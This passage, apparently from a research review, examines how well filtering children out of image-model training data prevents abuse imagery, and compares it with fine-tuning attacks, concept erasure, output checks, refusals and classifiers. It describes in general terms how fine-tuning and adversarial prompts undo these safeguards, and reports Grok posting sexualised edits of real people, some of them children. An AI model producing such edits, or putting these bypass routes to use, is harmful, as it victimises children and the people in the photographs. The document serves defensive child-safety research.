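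The two results are compatible if the effect of filtering depends on whether the model can build the missing concept from the remaining data. Weapons and frightened people both appear in harmless pictures, and a model can combine them. Combining familiar animals is unlikely to reproduce Sprigatito's specific design. Children fall somewhere between these cases. A model that has seen only adults may be able to draw someone who could pass for 16, but it has seen much less that resembles a toddler. The age shift fits this explanation, but it could also occur if the detector misses teenagers more often than small children.

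The text encoder may also be part of the problem. When Friedrich and colleagues used an encoder that other researchers had trained to avoid unsafe meanings, the rate of unsafe outputs with no unsafe training images fell from 16.6% to 9.6%. A developer who filtered out images of children might get a similar benefit from an encoder that contained less information about children, but neither team tested this.

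### Whether small models predict large ones

Commercial models train on hundreds or thousands of times as many images as CC3M contains. Creţu and colleagues argue that filtering would work even less well at that scale, because a larger dataset retains more images of children at the same detection rate, and a model trained on more data generalises better. They therefore treat their CC3M result as an upper limit on how difficult the attack would be.

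The number of missed images may matter less than this suggests. If the threshold for "child" is close to the 200 to 700 images that Verma and colleagues estimated for people and artistic styles, the missed images of children exceeded it by at least 14 times in CC3M and 740 times in LAION-Face. That would explain why both models could depict children, and adding millions more images might change little. The experiment fits this pattern, since the LAION-Face model had 53 times as many missed images but its query count was only slightly lower (9, compared with 12).

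The share of the training data that shows children may be a better guide than the number. It fell from about 7% to 0.6% in CC3M and from 11.9% to 2.1% in LAION-Face. If the detection rate stays the same, this share does not grow with the size of the dataset. Friedrich and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other for unsafe images:

| Training images | Unsafe training images | Share unsafe | Unsafe output |
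|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

Increasing the number of unsafe images eightfold made no significant difference when their share of the dataset stayed the same. The same 96,000 unsafe images had a much larger effect when they made up more of the dataset. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so models with the same share of unsafe images in their training data also processed such images about equally often. Developers usually train longer on larger datasets, but in a separate test, doubling the training time at a fixed share barely changed the result (18.4% and 18.8%).

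The argument from better generalisation is harder to assess. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, tripling the size of the model made almost no difference. When the training data had no unsafe images, 16.3% of the larger model's output was unsafe, compared with 16.6% of the smaller model's. But even the larger model is small by commercial standards. They also tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the rate of unsafe output rose by about six percentage points a year. Newer models' greater ability to follow prompts and produce realistic pictures could explain part of that rise, and so could differences in the companies' policies.

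Filtering is therefore unlikely to work much better on a large model than on a small one if the detector is equally good. It could plausibly work worse, but this hasn't been proven. The missing experiment would train a series of models on data containing, for example, 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images of children. At about 480 GPU-hours per model, a well-funded laboratory could run it. The results would show whether a model needs a minimum number of images to learn the concept "child", and whether any realistic detector would miss fewer than that.

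### Whether a result about glasses carries over to sexual content

The glasses result may carry over to other combinations because child filtering weakens only the model's ability to depict a child, which all of these prompts require. The experiment measured how much of that ability survived. If success depends on the product of separate abilities, as Okawa and colleagues proposed, the filter should reduce the success rate by a similar proportion whether the prompt mentions glasses or something else.

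The query count for glasses would not apply to sexual content, which is harder to depict. Suppose an unfiltered model succeeded 10% of the time, which means a query count of 29. If filtering cut that rate by three-quarters, to 2.5%, the count would rise to 119, or about ten minutes at five seconds an image. The conclusion that filtering gives weak protection against prompting would therefore hold even if the proxy were considerably wrong.

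However, there are good reasons to doubt that the proportion would stay the same. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and children wear them in many ordinary photographs, so the unfiltered models had probably seen the exact combination. Sexual content changes much more of the picture. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only images with faces, that many of these show no body, and that the people in them are clothed. A model could learn a child's face from the missed photographs without learning enough to depict the rest. In that case, filtering would protect better against CSAM than the experiment suggests.

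The proxy could also mislead in the other direction. A model trained on a lot of adult sexual content may handle the sexual half of the combination very well. Some offenders avoid showing faces so that nobody can identify the victim, and a test based on faces can't measure whether filtering would prevent such images.

Friedrich and colleagues measured nudity and sexual content directly, in images that did not involve children. Of the nine categories, these two rose most consistently with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship. A model's ability to depict nudity apparently depends heavily on having nudity in its training data. This supports removing sexual content as a safeguard, alone or together with removing images of children. It doesn't establish how well a model trained without images of children would combine children and sexual content,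 and Friedrich and colleagues say that their measurements are not evidence about illegal content.

A harder proxy, perhaps one involving the whole body or an unusual pose, would be a better test. Creţu and colleagues point out that this might require larger datasets, because a small model may not be able to produce such a picture even when trained on unfiltered data.

Thorn, which recommends separating children from sexual content in training data, also treats the question as unresolved. It worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University to publish a list of 15 open problems in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues). The first is to what degree partial data cleaning can guarantee that a model cannot depict CSAM. Kale and colleagues want formal guarantees because researchers cannot legally test a model exhaustively, and they call for more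 studies with proxy datasets.

Later work has built on the finding without repeating the experiment. A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *On the Limitations of Concept Unlearning as a Mitigation Strategy* (2026), cites recent evidence that dataset filtering is insufficient and examines methods that try to erase the concept "child" from a trained model. It found these methods much less effective for "child" and similar concepts than for everyday objects, especially with detailed prompts.

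## Why fine-tuning restores what filtering removed

The simulated attackers described so far changed only their prompts, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it further. When Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models, most of the protection disappeared.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning repeats the original training procedure on a new and much smaller set of captioned pictures. If W stands for the parameters at the start, the fine-tuned model has the parameters

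W′ = W + ΔW

where the change, ΔW, is usually small. The model therefore keeps nearly everything it knew and gains something new.

Fine-tuning needs only a small set of images because a model trained only on adults has already learned how light falls on skin and where the eyes sit in a face. It has to learn only how children differ. Once it has linked those differences to a word, it can combine that word with others from its original training.

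Personalisation is a narrower kind of fine-tuning that uses a few pictures to teach a model the likeness of one person or object and link it to a name. People use it to put themselves or their pets into invented scenes, and offenders use it to make abuse images of children they know or have found online.

Creţu and colleagues express the effect on security as a condition on the attacker's time:

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

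Here t₁ is the time it takes to alter the model, t₂ is the time it takes to generate and judge one image, Q is the number of queries, and t_max is a period long enough to count as safe. An attacker with an open-weight model can spend time altering it to reduce Q, so the defence works only if t₁ is very long. In these experiments, t₁ was a tiny fraction of the roughly 480 GPU-hours each original model took to train. One person can also alter the model once and share it, so t₁ is zero for later users.

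### The filtered models after fine-tuning

Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned each filtered model on ordinary pictures of children and repeated the test with a child wearing glasses, their harmless stand-in for CSAM. They did not select pictures with glasses, because the models had already seen glasses on adults. Raters judged 100 images from each fine-tuned model:

| Compared with the unfiltered model | CC3M, filtered | CC3M, filtered then fine-tuned | LAION-Face, filtered | LAION-Face, filtered then fine-tuned |
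|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra prompts needed | about 10 | 1 | about 7 | 0 |
| Drop in raters' confidence (points) | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Increase in perceived age (years) | 7.9 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 3.3 |

Counting prompts makes the recovery look more complete than it was. An attacker needs two prompts at any success rate between 78% and 95%, and three at any rate between 63% and 78%, so a noticeable drop in the success rate can add just one prompt. Raters' confidence recovered by about 60% on CC3M and 80% on LAION-Face. But the remaining shortfall is no obstacle to someone who can generate another image in a few seconds.

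The age shift was the most lasting effect of the filter. After fine-tuning, the children still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models. But their average perceived age had fallen from about 15 to 11.3 on CC3M and 9.9 on LAION-Face. Fine-tuning therefore removed more than half of whatever benefit the filter had in making young children hard to depict. The team tried only one way of fine-tuning each model, so a more determined attacker might undo more of the filter's effect.

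This also matters for companies that sell fine-tuning on closed-weight models. The pictures in this experiment were ordinary, so a check for known abuse images would not have flagged them. A company would have to consider what its model could do after training on a customer's pictures, as well as whether the pictures were legal.

To test personalisation, Creţu and colleagues chose three child actors who had become famous too recently to appear in the training data under their names. They confirmed that the models could not depict these children by name, then personalised both the filtered and the unfiltered models. Five internal raters judged the results, because the researchers considered it unethical to send pictures of identifiable children to paid strangers. The raters were about as confident with the filtered models as with the unfiltered ones that the images showed a child wearing glasses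 and that it was the right child.

Three children and five raters are too few to rule out a small effect. On CC3M, filtering lowered confidence by an estimated 0.36 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.8 to a rise of about 0.1, but not with the drop of more than two points that filtering achieved against plain prompting. The likely reason is that the fine-tuning photographs show the model what this child looks like, so it hardly matters whether it has seen other children.

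### Adding a concept that was never there

The filters had missed thousands of children, so fine-tuning may only have strengthened a concept that the models had already partly learned. To test what happens after perfect filtering, Creţu and colleagues returned to Sprigatito, the cartoon character that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not draw because the character debuted after the model was trained. They fine-tuned the model on pictures of Sprigatito and prompted it for images of the character wearing glasses. One researcher checked 100 of the resulting images and counted 87 successes.

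The name might have helped, since it contains "gatito", Spanish for "little cat", so the researchers scrambled its letters into a meaningless word and tried again. The model learned the character and could place it in a forest, but couldn't reliably add glasses. After the researchers retrained more of the model, it succeeded in 85 of 100 images. A familiar word apparently makes fine-tuning easier but isn't necessary.

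This is good evidence that people can add a concept to a model even if it was completely absent from the training data. It is much weaker evidence about how hard it would be to add children. Sprigatito has one fixed design, so learning it is more like learning one person's likeness than learning a varied category. A cartoon also remains recognisable when details are wrong, whereas people notice small mistakes in a realistic human face. However, a model trained on images of adults already has most of what it needs to depict a child, which may make a child easier to learn than an invented animal.

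An experiment on art comes closer to the case of children because it removed a whole category. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a model on about nine million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and other art. They checked 10,000 of the remaining pictures by hand and found artwork in about 70, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, but no paintings. They also trained the autoencoder from scratch and used a text encoder trained only on text, so the model couldn't have learned the look of paintings from a pretrained component. Creţu and colleagues' main experiment left that possibility open.

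The team then fine-tuned the model separately on the work of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings for each. In a survey, 76% of participants thought the fine-tuned model's pictures matched the artist's style better than those of an ordinary Stable Diffusion model prompted with the artist's name. The fine-tuned model did about as well as Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on the same paintings. Only a different technique, which drew on the art in Stable Diffusion's original training data, clearly beat it.

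Ren and colleagues also traced which training images contributed most to some of the results. The top contributors to the imitations of Matisse and Lichtenstein were photographs from the original training. The model had built much of its "art" from what it learned from pictures of the real world, and a model trained on adults would presumably learn about children in the same way, by building on what it learned from adults. The comparison isn't perfect, since each round of fine-tuning taught one artist's style, and style depends more on colour and brushwork than on body shape. There seems to be no published test in which researchers trained a model without any images of children and then tried to add them.

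### Why filtering lasted longer in language models

The best evidence that the effects of filtering can survive fine-tuning comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the models to know nothing about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a long list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did far worse than an unfiltered one on questions about a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge, and about as well on unrelated subjects.

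O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one update of the parameters) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier defences, which developers apply to a finished model, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not weaken the filter's effect either, although it quickly undid one of the earlier defences.

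That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about one for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more, and they expect the main difficulty to be finding good training material. The 24,453 documents they used came from a project that reportedly spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Computing costs much less. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost under $100 if the data were at hand, and they reversed filtering in their own models for about $80.

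Scarcity of data is hardly an obstacle to reversing child filtering. Expert texts on dangerous biology are rare, but pictures of children are among the most common kinds of pictures, and they remain widely available after a filter removes them from one dataset.

A model also has far less to relearn about children than about biology. A biology test covers many separate facts, and learning how one virus spreads doesn't show how another does. "Child" is a single visual concept, and most of what it involves also appears in pictures of adults. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, and poorly against general tendencies such as writing abusive text. A child's appearance isn't precise knowledge in their sense, though it isn't a tendency either, and a model can learn part of it from the images that remain.

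The two experiments also differ in how often the attacker's model must succeed. O'Brien and colleagues measured how many questions a model answered correctly across a whole test. Someone generating images can discard the failures, so a model that succeeds a third of the time is already useful to them.

Filtered language models and filtered image models seem to share one weakness. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered language model a passage containing the answer to a question, it used the passage about as well as an unfiltered model did. Someone who gives an image model a photograph of a child to alter is likewise supplying the information that the filter removed.

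These differences make it plausible that filtering is much weaker for images than for text, but nobody has compared them under the same conditions. *Deep Ignorance* also has limits. Its models were well behind the best open models of their size, its tests were mostly multiple-choice, and other ways of fine-tuning might have restored more of what filtering removed.

### Models designed to resist fine-tuning

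Some researchers accept that filtering alone won't last and try to make the finished model hard to retrain. For text-to-image models, this is called immunisation. *GIFT* (2025) explains that the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that it fails, while trying to keep the model able to learn harmless things. It also found that simple fine-tuning brings back concepts erased from a finished model, which immunisation is meant to prevent.

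So far, immunizing models against harmful fine-tuning doesn't work reliably. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods fail when the real attack differs from the simulated one, and that in many cases the protected model relearns the harmful ability nearly as well as an unprotected one. This should lower confidence in individual successes, such as a 2025 method whose protected model reportedly withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images and could still learn from harmless ones.

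Another idea is to act during the original training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models on data with medical text filtered out. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how many tokens of medical research it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. For their largest model, with about one billion parameters, it took 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 2.1 million after filtering plus the reverse steps, over 20 times as many. For their smallest model, about a ninth of that size, adding the reverse steps only tripled the number of tokens, so the method may become more useful as models grow.

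Even 2.1 million tokens is only roughly a ten-thousandth of what the model originally trained on. Filtering alone lasted for only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning here, but for hundreds of millions in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies used different subjects, models and tests (predicting medical text versus answering exam questions), but the gap is still a reason not to treat either number as typical of filtering.

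Glarou and Jaggi did not test image models. A developer who copied their method for child filtering would have to keep the removed pictures of children and train against them, which would conflict with the privacy reasons for removing them. It might also damage the model's pictures of young adults. In the language models, performance in biology fell more than in subjects further from medicine, but less than in medicine itself.

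Most methods of making a model resist harmful fine-tuning require the developer to train on examples of the harm, which almost no developer may lawfully do with child sexual abuse material. In *Position*, a later version of their list of open problems, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) therefore call for methods that don't need the harmful material. They also describe a more specific and largely unexplored goal, a model that could be fine-tuned on images of children or on adult sexual content but would break down if someone tried to add both. This would suit the problem better than blocking all fine-tuning, since illustrators and film studios have good reasons to fine-tune models on pictures of children. Kale and colleagues add that there are few defences against the lightweight forms of fine-tuning that offenders use, which train a small add-on and leave the original parameters unchanged.

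### Whether an obstacle still helps if people can remove it

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) accepts that enough fine-tuning can always teach a model to produce sexual content, but argues that filtering is still worthwhile because it adds work that many people won't do. It cites the history of Stable Diffusion as evidence. The 1.x models were unfiltered, the 2.x models were filtered, and Stability AI appears to have gone back to including sexual content in the training data for SDXL.

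On a popular site for sharing modified models, Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.x with a sexual-content tag, 19,015 of SDXL and only 186 of 2.x. When 2.x was released, some users predicted that people would restore the filtered content within weeks. Few did, which suggests that filtering can have an effect even when fine-tuning could reverse it.

The raw counts exaggerate the effect, because 2.x was unpopular for every purpose. For every 100 modified versions without a sexual-content tag, 1.x had 49 with one, SDXL had 69 and 2.x had 20. By that measure, sexual use was lower for 2.x by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.5, rather than 100 or 200. The filter may explain part of the general unpopularity, since some users said they abandoned 2.x because of it. But 2.x also differed from its predecessor in other ways, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that these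 differences and users' preferences may have contributed.

The comparison concerns adult sexual content and a filter that left children in, so it doesn't directly test child filtering. People could also keep using the older, unfiltered model they had already downloaded. Their choice shows that many people avoid a filtered model when they have another, but not how many would have fine-tuned 2.x if it had been the only model available.

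## Side effects of child filtering, and the other safeguards

Photographs of children also show parents, toys and playgrounds, so deleting the photographs leaves the model with fewer examples of these things too. Other safeguards act later, on the finished model, its users' requests or its output, and most leave the model able to draw a child.

### Damage to related concepts

Creţu and colleagues first looked for damage with CMMD, a measure of image quality. It compares a model's images for a set of captions with real images that have the same captions, and a lower score means the two sets are more alike. They scored the CC3M and LAION-Face models against four collections of captioned images and found a significant change in only two of the eight comparisons, both for CC3M, where the scores got worse by 3% and 5%.

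CMMD gives one score for thousands of images of many subjects, so it may barely change even if the model gets much worse at one of them. The team therefore tested three subjects that often appear with children. They prompted each model 50 times with a single word, "playground", "mother" or "woman", using the same starting noise for the filtered and unfiltered models. Raters scored from −3 to 3 how confident they were that an image showed a playground or, for the other two words, a woman aged 18 or over. They also estimated the age of the oldest person and noted whether the image looked like a doll or an artwork.

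The team repeated the test with a second pair of filtered models, whose training data they filtered with detectors that wrongly removed fewer images. The table compares each filtered model with the unfiltered one. A dash means no statistically significant change.

| Prompt and measure | CC3M, main filter | CC3M, fewer false alarms | LAION-Face, main filter | LAION-Face, fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
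| Playground: confidence | – | −0.9 | −2.3 | −1.8 |
| Mother: confidence | +1.0 | +0.8 | – | +0.6 |
| Mother: perceived age | +12.5 years | +13.6 years | +8.8 years | – |
| Mother: odds of a doll or artwork | – | × 3.6 | × 3.7 | × 3.4 |
| Woman: odds of a doll or artwork | – | – | × 2.2 | – |

The main filter made playgrounds much harder to generate for models trained on LAION-Face, but not for those trained on CC3M. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures mostly belong to children, so the filter probably removed most of those pictures. Most CC3M images show no people, so plenty of pictures of empty playgrounds should remain after filtering.

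After filtering, raters were slightly more confident that images for the prompt "mother" showed an adult woman, probably because she no longer appeared with a baby. Koltermann reports that the unfiltered models often drew mothers with babies, and that the babies disappeared after filtering. The women also looked roughly 9 to 13 years older. A likely reason is that the filter removes pictures of young mothers with toddlers but keeps pictures of middle-aged women with their grown-up daughters. The researchers also noticed more head coverings among the filtered models' mothers, though they didn't measure this.

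For the prompt "woman", the only significant effect was that the LAION-Face model generated more dolls and artworks. The detailed results show no significant change in age on either dataset, although the paper's introduction lists young women among the things that became harder to generate from that prompt.

Reducing false alarms had mixed results. On LAION-Face, it cut the benchmark false positive rate from 18.1% to 7.8% and lowered the detection rate by only about one percentage point. Mothers no longer looked significantly older, and women no longer looked more like artworks. But on CC3M, playgrounds became significantly harder to generate than with no filter, and mothers looked more like artworks. The paper doesn't explain this. One possible reason is that the second CC3M detector used a language model to read captions, which may well infer from the word "playground" that a child is present.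 The results could also be due to chance, since the team trained only one model per filter.

Creţu and colleagues expect a larger dataset to reduce some of these side effects, because billions of images would still include many playgrounds after filtering. They don't expect it to correct the skew in mothers' ages. If the filter removes a larger share of young mothers than of older ones, older mothers will be overrepresented in the remaining images, however large the dataset is.

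OpenAI had a similar problem in 2022 when it removed sexual and violent images from the training data of DALL-E 2. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions, while "man" became only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the web showed women in sexualised settings more often, and that its classifiers might also be biased. It largely corrected the imbalance by giving more weight during training to the kinds of images that the filter had made rarer. The same correction might help with young mothers, since some appear in photographs without their children, but it can't do much for a subject that has almost disappeared, such as playgrounds in LAION-Face.

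### Lawful uses of pictures of children

Child filtering is meant to leave the model unable to depict children, but this also prevents legitimate uses. A publisher couldn't use the model to illustrate a schoolbook, and a family couldn't use it to put the grandchildren on a birthday card. A hospital couldn't use it to make a leaflet showing what a rash looks like on a toddler or how to hold a baby during an injection. Child-protection charities also need pictures of children, and have good reasons not to use photographs of real ones.

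This demand could also undermine the filter. If illustrators want an open-weight model that can draw children, somebody will probably fine-tune one on ordinary pictures of children and share it. Doing so would be legal, and offenders could then download the model.

### Where the alternatives act

The main alternatives differ in how late they act and in who can switch them off:

| Safeguard | Where it acts | Who can remove it |
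|---|---|---|
| Child filtering | Training data | Anyone who can fine-tune the model |
| Concept erasure | Weights of the finished model | Anyone who can fine-tune it, and sometimes a user with the right prompt |
| Prompt and output checks | Before and after each image | The company, or anyone who runs an open-weight model |
| Refusal to depict or edit minors | Each request | The same people |
| Classifiers for abuse images | Training data, uploads and output | Whoever operates the service |
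| Rules at hosting sites | Distribution of models | The site, or an uploader who moves elsewhere |

### Checks on prompts and outputs

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how well such checks work. One check reads the request before the model draws anything. Another examines any uploaded picture, and then the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce many kinds of forbidden images, including violence and sexual content, and generated 3,112 images from them. An automated grader judged that 685 broke the rules. The image check caught 87.3% of these, the prompt check caught 77.2%, and at least one of them caught 96.1%. The remaining 27 would have reached the user. If the two checks' mistakes were unrelated, only about 20 would have, so the checks are slightly more likely to miss the same images than they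 would be by chance.

A forbidden image therefore got through in 0.87% of attempts, which corresponds to a query count of about 340, compared with 12 for child filtering on CC3M. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's test covered all its policies and not child safety specifically, and the two teams tried to generate different images with very different models. Still, checks of this quality seem to be a bigger obstacle than child filtering, as long as they stay switched on.

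The same model has a "thinking" mode, which often turns a forbidden request into a harmless picture. Only 6.7% of its images broke the rules, against 22.0% in the standard mode. But the checks caught just 87.5% of the rule-breaking images, perhaps because the requests that still succeeded were harder to recognise. The final failure rate was 0.84%, almost the same as in the standard mode. A safeguard that works well alone may therefore add little to a system that already has others.

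OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, breaks the results down by policy. For sexual content, 0.52% of the hostile prompts got an unsafe image past the checks, compared with 2.07% for the previous model. These percentages would fit a test of 193 prompts in which the new model let one image through and the previous model let four through. OpenAI says the difference isn't statistically significant, and with so few prompts the true rate for the new model could be almost 3%. The published results don't include a separate figure for minors, although OpenAI says it runs additional evaluations for content involving them.

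Kale and colleagues point out that test prompts may not resemble what offenders type, and that no public benchmark exists for comparing such checks. Most organisations can't lawfully hold the images needed to train an accurate classifier.

### Refusing to edit pictures of children

A company can also refuse to depict children, or to edit photographs of them, without retraining its model. When OpenAI launched the image generator in GPT-4o in March 2025, users could ask for pictures of children but couldn't edit uploaded photographs of real-looking children. A company can exempt some users from a rule like this, such as a vetted schoolbook publisher, whereas filtering the training data takes the ability away from everyone.

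The company still has to recognise minors, and age estimators often mistake teenagers for adults. But the company can be more cautious than a developer filtering a dataset, because wrongly refusing to edit a 22-year-old's photograph annoys one customer, who can complain, and does not damage the model.

The Grok scandal shows what can happen without such a rule. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI and is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began replying to other people's photographs with requests that Grok undress the person or put them in a bikini. Grok posted the edited pictures publicly. Most showed women, but some showed children.

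The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate came from a random sample of 20,000 images, so the figure for children rests on about a hundred pictures. The center also counted images of people in swimwear and underwear, and many of the images would not meet the legal definition of CSAM. Even so, the estimate implies that a mainstream product was making roughly 2,000 sexualised pictures of children a day.

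xAI's rules already prohibited the sexualisation of children, so what failed was enforcement. On 9 January 2026, X restricted image generation in public replies to paying subscribers, which gave the company more information about who was asking but didn't stop the edits. Within a week it announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. Reuters reporters who later uploaded photographs of themselves and their colleagues found that Grok would still sexualise many of them. The affair led to investigations and new laws in several countries.

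Child filtering would probably have made little difference, because the users supplied the photographs of children. There seems to be no published test of editing with a model trained without images of children. Such a model might distort a child's face or make it look older. The closest evidence is Creţu and colleagues' personalisation test, in which filtering had hardly any effect once the model had a few photographs of a particular child.

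Removing sexual content from the training data would have done more to prevent images of nudity than images of bikinis, because bikinis are common in ordinary holiday photographs. The more useful safeguards in this case were refusing to make such edits and checking the resulting images, both of which X added late.

### Erasing a concept after training

Concept erasure tries to remove an ability from a finished model. It is much cheaper than filtering the data and training again, and a developer can do it after discovering a problem. In a well-known method from 2023, Rohit Gandikota and colleagues start with the noise that the original model estimates in an image x. Call this ε(x) without a prompt and ε(x, c) with a prompt that names the unwanted concept c. The difference between the two is the direction in which the prompt pushes the picture. They then train the model so that, when it receives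 the prompt c, it estimates

ε(x) − η [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

Here η is a positive number that sets the strength of the effect. The minus sign makes the prompt steer the picture away from the concept instead of toward it. The method needs only the concept's name, not images of it, which is an advantage when the images are illegal.

After erasure, a model may still be able to generate the concept by other means. Kale and colleagues note that erasure methods are vulnerable to adversarial prompts and offer only probabilistic guarantees. Erasure also works poorly for the concept "child", and simple fine-tuning tends to reverse it.

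When abuse images are found in training data after a model's release, Kale and colleagues want to meet a stricter standard: the images should have no effect on what the model generates. The reliable way to do this is to retrain the model from scratch without them, which is usually too expensive. This would be the right standard for removing the record of a crime against a child, but it wouldn't prevent new abuse imagery, because the model could still combine concepts it learned from other images.

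### Classifiers for abuse images

Unlike hash matching, a classifier can flag abuse images that nobody has catalogued. A company can use one on training data, uploads and its model's output. OpenAI (2026) released such a classifier on 16 November 2026, with a model card that describes how it was built and how well it works. NCMEC helped train and evaluate the classifier, which gave OpenAI lawful access to material from past cases.

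ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls this the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST makes free safety software and was a launch partner. The classifier is free, but organisations that want it must show that they can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images, so each flag is about twice as likely to be correct. The classifier also has a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. At fal, a company that hosts generative models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier caught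 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualised children. The two companies' figures measure different things, because fal's 72% shows how often a confident flag was right but not how many abuse images the classifier missed.

The most worrying result is that the main signal, a classifier, missed more of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that it flagged 61.3% of those images, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed about 39% of them, roughly two and a half to four times the share it missed for the other groups. If the test images are representative, a company that relied on this classifier would protect Black children considerably less than other children.

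Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap, and argue that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers are any better, since their makers publish nothing comparable. The argument is fair, but Camille François, a co-author, works with ROOST and so isn't a disinterested judge of the launch. ROOST adds that the classifier was weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI hadn't tested it on video. The lack of video testing matters because the Internet Watch Foundation found thousands of AI-generated abuse videos in 2025.

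A classifier also doesn't stop someone from making images with a model they run at home. They have no reason to run the classifier, so an image can be detected only once they upload it somewhere.

### Rules at sites that host models

Model-sharing sites can refuse or delete models built to produce abuse imagery, which makes those models harder for less skilled offenders to find. This is one of the few safeguards that can still apply to open-weight models. However, the sites can't recall copies already downloaded, and the uploader can try another site.

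Such a rule is hard to enforce. Kale and colleagues explain that current methods for finding out whether a model was trained on CSAM involve prompting it for such images, which would break US law. Sites could instead compare uploads with a list of cryptographic hashes of known abusive models, but a trivial change to a file gives it a different hash. Reviewing every upload by hand isn't realistic either, because people upload thousands of models, apps and services every day.

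Many uploaders are hobbyists who modify someone else's model. Kale and colleagues observe that safety work mostly addresses companies, and that hobbyists may lack the resources or incentive to keep a model's safeguards in place. Publishing which models have safeguards might encourage better habits, but it would also show offenders which ones don't.

### Defence in depth

Companies with closed-weight models usually combine several safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) says that Runway, which sells tools for generating video and images, keeps sexual content out of its training data, whether it shows minors or adults. The company also scans all user uploads, looks for attempts to generate abuse imagery, has people review what its systems flag, and permanently bans offenders. It sent 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025. Runway doesn't say that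 it removes ordinary pictures of children.

The case for adding child filtering to such a system is that safeguards can multiply one another's effect. If a model would produce an unwanted image in 10% of attempts and the other checks miss 4% of those images, an attacker succeeds 0.4% of the time and needs about 750 prompts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If filtering cuts the rate at which the model produces such images by three-quarters, as it did for glasses on CC3M, the attacker needs about 3,000 prompts. A filter that added only ten prompts by itself would add more than 2,000 when combined with these checks.

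How much those extra prompts matter depends on what gets an attacker banned. Suppose the company closes an account the first time it catches an abusive image in the output. Each abusive image the model generates then has a 4% chance of getting through and a 96% chance of ending the account, whether or not the training data was filtered. Filtering means the attacker needs more prompts to reach either outcome, but it doesn't change the odds. Someone with 74 accounts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one image in both cases.

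Filtering adds more protection when the company acts on suspicious prompts, because each extra prompt a user needs is another chance to notice the attempt. According to Newsroom America, ChatGPT now pauses an account for 24 hours when a user tries to find abusive material, and repeated violations can lead to closure or a report to the authorities. If an image service did the same for every suspicious prompt, ten extra prompts would delay a user by ten days, unless the service closed the account first.

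Creţu and colleagues tested filtering only in isolation, and they agree that it should also be tested alongside other defences. But they doubt that small barriers will deter such motivated offenders, who can open several accounts to get more attempts. The most determined can also avoid the whole system by using an open-weight model, which many already prefer.

That objection is strong for committed offenders and weaker for everyone else. Many people used Grok to undress strangers when the feature was free and public and they could use it by posting a reply. It is hard to believe that all of them would have learned to run a model at home. The popularity of different Stable Diffusion versions also suggests that inconvenience puts many people off. For casual users, though, a working refusal already prevents most misuse, so child filtering would matter mainly when the refusals and checks fail,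 and then only for images that users create from text.

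## Testing models when the test output would be illegal

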